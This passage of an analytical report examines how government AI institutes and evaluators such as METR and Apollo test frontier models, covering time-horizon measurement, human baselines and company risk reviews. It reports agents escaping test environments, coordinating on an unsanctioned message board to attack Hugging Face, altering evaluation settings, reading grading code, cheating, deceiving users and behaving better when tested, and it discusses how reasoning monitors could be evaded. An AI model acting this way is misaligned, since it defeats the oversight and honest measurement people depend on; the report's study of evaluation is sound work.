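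| Who controls the test | The developer can limit or withdraw access | The institute |
| What a bad result can change | The release date or the safeguards | Warnings, purchasing rules and defences, because nobody can recall the weights |

The strongest models are closed. The British institute found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier in cybersecurity tests. A government that tested only open models would learn about a new danger months after the most advanced companies had created it.

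### The American institute under new management

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he said people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and that this would no longer limit innovators, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute's mission now includes defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

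The institute's testing changed less than its name. It still leads unclassified evaluations of dangers that the companies' frameworks also cover, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also kept a taskforce that connects it with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA. The taskforce had grown by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute's mission is to focus on "demonstrable risks", which could leave less room for work on models that pursue their own goals, though it has written about agents that cheat on tests.

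Leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, the third head to leave in about a year. The head of NIST is now filling in. This turnover is a serious problem because the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, and companies need to know whom they are dealing with and whether that person's promises about confidentiality will last.

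The public also learns less than it did. In June, officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume. In a letter his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help American developers and had made businesses aware of security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The pause was not complete, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out three weeks later. In November, however, the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

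Control of the institute is also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the institute's senior officials will work for the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or bury inconvenient findings, while others think the institute could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because working closer to the president gives the institute a better chance of stopping a dangerous release but less chance of telling the public about it.

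### An accord, a task force and a European power

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the controls as voluntary.

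The accord gives independent evaluators a more obvious role than the government's own institute, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. But some White House officials distrust those evaluators because they see existing testing groups as too close to the leading companies, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. A well-funded government institute would be one way to address this concern, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support.

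Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to bring together federal AI work and the government's dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that American testing will move further towards national security, whatever happens to the institute.

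The British institute has had an easier time. It has outlasted the government that created it and kept growing, and its funding page mentions long-term commitments. Its access still has no legal basis. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering independent checks and the disclosure of risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. The institute will therefore probably depend on goodwill for at least another year.

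The European Union gained the power to compel access to models before it had the capacity to use it, whereas the British institute can test models but cannot compel access. Under the European Commission's new powers, a developer that wants to sell in Europe cannot simply decline a test. The EU's AI Office, which acts for the Commission, is still acquiring the expertise to run these tests and buys some of it from outside, including from METR.

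The first big test of the European powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the office could examine models on the market but might have much less authority over unreleased models.

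### What frameworks gave the institutes

National security concerns, which did not depend on any company's framework, best explain why the institutes have survived. They account for the British institute's intelligence staff, the American taskforce, the tests of Chinese models and the agreements of May 2026. They also explain why an administration that disliked the word "safety" kept the testers.

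Diplomacy explains more about when the institutes appeared and how they cooperated. The British institute launched at a summit, and the agreement between the two governments led to joint tests. An international network of testing bodies still meets to agree on methods, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. But the trouble over access in early 2024 suggests that it was easier for a summit to get companies to promise pre-release testing than to provide it.

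Frameworks probably did little to create the institutes but somewhat more to make their tests useful. A framework supplies a threshold to test against. Suppose the British institute finds that a new OpenAI model completes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network with no defenders, in nine attempts out of ten. On its own, the result would show only that the model is better than its predecessor. To count as Critical under OpenAI's framework, the model would have to do more, such as attack a well-defended target. The result would not show that the model had reached that level, but it would be a good reason to run a harder test before release.

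The other benefit is a team inside the company that can act on the findings. Someone has to provide a version of the model without safeguards, explain how to get the best from it, and take the results to whoever approves the release. Frameworks made this work a regular part of releasing a model at OpenAI and Anthropic, though they did not start it. Besides testing finished models, the British institute now runs test attacks on frontier companies' internal monitoring systems, which would be hard to arrange without colleagues inside those companies.

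Government institutes also influenced companies' frameworks. In September 2024 the British institute invited papers for a conference meant to speed up the design of frameworks, and in February 2025 it published work on how safety cases could help developers implement them. Some of what companies appear to have contributed to government testing may therefore have originated in the government's own work on their frameworks.

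The American executive order may make government testers less dependent on frameworks. Until now, a developer could decide which level of cyber ability was dangerous, and an institute could test for it. Under the order, federal agencies choose the level, using a classified test. Because the test is classified, developers can't easily design a model to pass it, but independent evaluators can't check whether it is any good.

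## What happens to the tests as models reach and pass expert level

A company or government that sets a capability threshold needs a test that can distinguish a model just below it from one just above it. Most such tests compare the model with people. Testers check its answers against experts' answers, measure how long a skilled person would take to do the same work, or see what people achieve with and without its help. These comparisons become less informative as models catch up with the people.

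### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a good example of this because METR publishes its data and code along with its results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation hires professionals to measure how long tasks take. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. They attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to a very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate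 or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each, every one marked as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

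p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

For example, suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, or two halvings, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance is about 20%.

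A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

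That difference matters for judging danger because an attacker can try again, and models with the same horizon can differ in how much retrying helps. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, but retrying doesn't help a model that always succeeds at a fifth of such tasks and always fails at the rest.

The people METR times are also new to each project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who works on the code every day. METR therefore thinks it probably overestimates how long experts would need.

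### A test suite that lasted weeks

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), so METR had to find longer ones as models improved. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on 29 January, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

Three weeks later, METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks were long enough. For the longest tasks, METR had also more often guessed how long people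 would take instead of measuring it.

The interval runs from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate, so most of the uncertainty is on the high side. A company that wants to show its model is still below a threshold needs a reliable upper limit, and a nearly saturated test can't provide one.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Staff time was also short. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, because testers have to set up the model, rerun attempts that failed for technical reasons and manually check suspicious successes for cheating. By August 2026, METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

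### The November update

METR's next update added much longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's January analysis had put the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 at 196 days, or about six and a half months.

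The 27-hour figure is close to the 24 hours that Cotra predicted in January for the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought that forecast had been much too conservative. The November figure shows how hard it was to interpret a result from a nearly saturated test, but it doesn't show which view was right, because the two suites differ.

The trend in models' time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% throughout. But counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

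At the November rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress (log₂ 2.3 × 3.6 ≈ 4.3). That hardly changes a forecast for 2030, but it could easily change whether this month's model counts as having crossed a threshold. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might make the doubling time wrong too.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's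 assumption held fairly well outside that range, so the recent doublings probably reflect larger gains in ability than some of the early ones.

METR also gave models tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, evaluators can't rely on models to design the next generation of tests.

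AI models appear to do much worse on ordinary work inside companies than on tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on real work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, which may account for some of the gap. Critics also suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

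A gap of that size is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is often easy to check. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents in early 2026 could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws, if progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary, so a long horizon on software tasks does not establish that a model could carry out a whole attack against people trying to stop it.

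### The cost of timing people

The work needed to time people on tasks could grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose METR wants 20 new tasks at the current horizon of 27 hours and times three people on each. That takes 20 × 3 × 27 = 1,620 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeds. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 272 hours in a year, and the same 60 timings would take about 16,300 hours, or some eight person-years.

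*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours could easily cost more than $1 million, or over $300 an hour. At $300 an hour, the first set of timings in the example would cost about $490,000 and the second about $4.9 million. METR had hoped to spend about $5 million on each of its main lines of work in 2026, so the second set would use up one of those budgets, though a frontier company could easily afford it. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring the cost to about $49 million.

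Money also can't make one person's attempt much shorter. Someone who works 40 hours a week puts in about 620 hours in 3.6 months. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 620 hours in spring 2028, and from then on it will double before anyone working those hours can finish a timed attempt at a task that long. Dividing the work among several people would help only a little, because METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts.

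### Developers who would not work without AI

METR has also tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up software development. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. After a follow-up, METR concluded that newer models probably did speed developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

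Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work and did not want to give it up. Others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which can distort the result. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI would halve the time on four of them, cutting the total from 100 hours to 80. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial would measure a fall from 70 hours to 65, a saving of about 7% instead of 20%.

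Many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once, so time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much they get done.

This is a particular problem for thresholds based on automated AI research. As models become more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without them, and those who agree may be the people whom AI helps least. The trial would then underestimate AI's effect most when the effect was largest. Higher pay might bring back some who refused, but would not solve the problem of measuring several tasks at once.

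### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Biology trials still have a control group, but they take too long to keep up with new models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, held a trial to find out whether this kind of ability would help a novice in the lab. One of the people who ran it described the lessons in a post for METR.

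The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked on basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. The models showed signs of helping with individual steps, but did not significantly affect how many people completed all three core tasks. The result surprised most of the biologists and expert forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

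A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a real effect. Suppose 10% of people in each group had completed all three tasks. With about 76 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −9.5 to +9.5 percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed an effect that nearly doubled the success rate.

The participants may also not have got the most out of the models. For instance, 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. People with more practice, or with tools others had built around the model, might do better.

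The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions that Anthropic has used. According to the post, the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such a trial. A team of four spent more than a year on this one, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The post proposes a large trial about every six months, to check the quick tests that companies run on each model in between.

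That would work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later, but not for one whose weights are public, because people would have downloaded them before a worrying result came in. A novice trial also covers only one kind of threat. To learn whether AI helps experts design something new, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and decide how to measure success at work that nobody has done before.

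### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic has had the same difficulty judging biological risk. It uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for what Karnofsky called a grey zone, in which the evidence shows neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, and slower laboratory studies have not settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies end. Harder questions would distinguish between strong models, but they would still test knowledge rather than laboratory skill.

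A company can handle this ambiguity by adding safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The ambiguity is a bigger problem when a company wants others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but it now says its own uncertainty weakens its case. A competitor that doesn't want to pay for safeguards can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

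### Models that recognise a test

METR says AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and choose to behave better.

This can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of the situations where it has the chance, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see harmful behaviour in 1% of them. If the next model is no safer but recognises 99% of tests, the testers will see harmful behaviour in only 0.1%, which looks like a tenfold improvement.

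A model can deliberately fail a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't solve a difficult problem just by recognising that it is being tested. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. High scores still need checking, because METR found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some runs on long tasks that looked successful.

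The evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on ability tests, is weaker than the evidence that they behave better when tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5 before the model's release. Another AI model reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading for some other reason. METR's later report raises the possibility that capable models may sandbag.

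This method depends on models doing their difficult thinking in words that people or other models can read. In early 2026, METR found that the most advanced models still relied on such reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A future model might do its difficult thinking in some other form, or might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR has begun to study how well models can control what appears in that reasoning.

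METR is considering highly realistic simulations as another solution, but it isn't sure they are feasible. Testers would have to build an environment convincing enough to fool a model that may have more expertise in computer systems than they do. They would also have to keep updating it, since any unrealistic detail could reveal that it is a test.

### When agents under test reach real systems

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

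OpenAI also reported that five agents had reached its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). If an agent can change the settings or read the grading code, its score may no longer show what it can do. Weak containment can therefore make a test result unreliable as well as cause harm outside the test.

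METR had described similar behaviour two months before the break-in. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive METR found in July fits that pattern, but hundreds of agents pursuing a better score can still do serious damage.

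Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had incidents similar to OpenAI's, so better security at one company would not be enough. Anyone who tests strong agents needs to limit what the agents can reach, watch them while they run, and be able to stop them quickly.

It is hard to test a model thoroughly while keeping it contained. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards and give it tools, time and a lot of computing power to draw out its full ability. They may also want to give it internet access, because some tasks need it and because a model can more easily recognise an isolated environment as a test. These steps make an escape more likely or more harmful. Google DeepMind avoided part of the problem by leaving out the AI research tasks that needed the internet, but it therefore did not find out how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done on them.

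Strong containment also requires security specialists, whom companies and governments can afford more easily than a small nonprofit. Legal risk may add to the cost. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (November 2026). The lawsuit gives companies a reason to contain their tests better, but it could also make them reluctant to run the tests most likely to reveal dangerous skills, especially if a less realistic test would satisfy their framework.

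### What more money could fix

Evaluators could solve some of these problems with larger budgets. They could pay for more human timings, employ a permanent team to run biology trials, build more secure places to test agents, and run larger trials. In the invented biology example, narrowing the margin of error from 9.5 points to 3 would take about 770 people in each group, ten times as many as before. That would be expensive and difficult to organise, but researchers already know how to do it.

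Money helps less when a test takes a long time to run. A biology trial could keep recruiting participants and give each new one the latest model, so that results arrived regularly. But each participant would still need eight weeks in the laboratory, so the results would be for models that were at least eight weeks old.

Evaluators cannot measure a human baseline for a task that no human can do, however large their budget. The time horizon formula needs t, the time a person takes to complete a task, for every task. If nobody has completed a task, an expert can only guess what t would be if a person could do it. METR could report that a model had succeeded, which would be important, but it could not use the result to tell whether the model's horizon was 1,000 hours or 10,000.

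Testers might sometimes be unable to tell whether a model had succeeded. A program can check whether software runs, but if a model proposed a new biological weapon, experts would have to judge whether it could work, because nobody could responsibly build it to find out. If the design was beyond their understanding, they might wrongly conclude that it was a mistake.

More testing alone also can't solve sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. If a model fails a task a thousand times, either it can't do the task or it is choosing to fail, and testers can't tell which from another thousand failures. They need evidence other than the score, such as the model's reasoning or how it performs after further training on the task.

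Human comparisons will stop working in some areas sooner than in others. According to Kinniment and colleagues, on coding and optimisation tasks models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. People still judge better than models whether a new evaluation is worth running, and laboratory trials with novices can still produce useful results. Human comparisons will therefore probably stop working first for thresholds on cyberattacks and automated AI research, which depend heavily on coding ability.

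## Ways to judge systems that outperform their testers

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do serious harm. A company that can no longer show this has to argue that the model won't try, or that something would stop it. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched three main arguments a developer could make about scheming: that its model can't scheme, that it couldn't do much harm by scheming, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried. The first two depend on the model's limits, so they get weaker as models improve.

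### Outside review of risk reports

In a risk report, a company can combine test results with other evidence, such as how it trained a model and what its staff have seen the model do. An outside reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer must understand the argument and be able to trust the facts, but doesn't have to outperform the model at anything.

METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a detailed example. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around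 it.

METR found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand. Anthropic told employees in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

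METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Nobody has that second kind of evidence about a model on the day of its release, or about one that a company keeps for its own use.

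The review led to one clear correction. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a full draft in April. It expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from its updated review and kept its other objections. METR also recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of faster progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's August report estimated how much AI was speeding up its research, but the company was already tracking this in February, so METR may not have prompted the estimate.

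The August report also included a harder argument, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be working against the company. One of its claims was that the models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected their behaviour generally without anyone noticing. Anthropic supported this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, details of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. But it acknowledged that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, experience with earlier models will be a poor guide.

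Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So even a case built on several kinds of evidence depended mostly on what the models couldn't do. If a later model were more capable, METR might not accept the same evidence about training and behaviour as showing that the risk was low.

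### Measuring progress from a company's records

In November METR published a much deeper study of automated research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. With this kind of evidence, evaluators can measure how fast a company's models are improving without finding a person who can match them, which avoids one problem with human baselines.

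METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress, so these figures can't show whether the company has reached it.

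METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's access to the private version of the report let it see that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible.

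The threshold also depends on why progress has sped up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the experiments may not work.

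This method could fail on stronger systems because it relies on benchmarks, and Anthropic's were increasingly saturated. It also depends on the company's cooperation. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. In 2025, after its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

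### Assessing a whole company

A review of one model can miss dangers that come from how a company uses all its AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, using access they gave METR in early 2026. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

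That access included the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how the companies oversaw AI and how quickly their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval.

METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it looked at what the models could do in tests and in real use. Its open-ended challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight (METR, 2026). In another test, MirrorCode, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and current agents can complete tasks that would take people weeks. To judge motive, METR collected incidents of misbehaviour and rated how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly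 gone beyond what the user wanted. Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards.

METR thought agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. Its reassurance about larger ones again depended on the agents' limits, which it expected to weaken substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

A company-wide assessment covers models that the public never sees, and evaluators can repeat it on a schedule. But it depends on the company knowing what its agents are doing. METR could judge motive only from behaviour that someone had noticed, so a system that hid its actions very well could make both the company and METR think it was harmless.

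The procedure was also lenient toward the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. METR left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, because a developer with much worse results than its competitors might decline to take part next time.

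### Apollo's four claims

Apollo starts with what a developer would need to be able to say about its models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them or their successors. The four questions in its OpenAI pilot correspond to four claims that Apollo thinks developers must be able to make confidently if they are to continue safely:

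| What the developer must be able to claim | What an evaluator could examine | How the evidence could mislead with a much stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers | Training tasks and the behaviour they reward | People may not understand the tasks well enough to see what they reward |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion | What the model does when testers try to provoke it | The model may recognise the tests |
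| The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it | Records of internal use | An attempt may look like ordinary work |
| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | The reasoning the model writes down | The model may do the important reasoning elsewhere |

The evaluator's job is to verify or disprove each claim. Disproving a claim can be much easier than verifying it, because one clear attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, while no number of clean records can fully prove it. The OpenAI pilot is the first trial of this approach, and its main findings are still to come.

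Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI suggests that evaluators can track how training changes a model's aims as well as its abilities. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often, though this doesn't show that they would subvert OpenAI.

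The claim about training has an advantage over the others because a finished model can't change how people trained it. This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research, up from less than 1% in February. If earlier models design the training tasks, evaluators will also have to ask whether those models can be trusted.

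The claim about legible reasoning is already getting harder to defend. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

Several claims are most useful if they don't all fail for the same reason, and such shared failure is the main worry with a superhuman system. Suppose tests, records of internal use and written reasoning each have a 10% chance of missing a subversive model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model is good enough at hiding to evade all three. The chance of missing it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times higher.

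### AI systems as evaluators

Strong models produce far more text than people can check, so evaluators increasingly have other models read it, as METR did with GPT-5's reasoning.

Anthropic used the same approach on a much larger scale after its models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

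The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but four successes can't show that the search is reliable, because a search that caught only half of all serious incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic could learn more by planting hundreds of realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

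Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment section of its August risk report. Claude may be good at finding mistakes in a long technical argument, but it is a poor independent judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy. If training gave several Claude models the same hidden goal, the reviewer might have it too.

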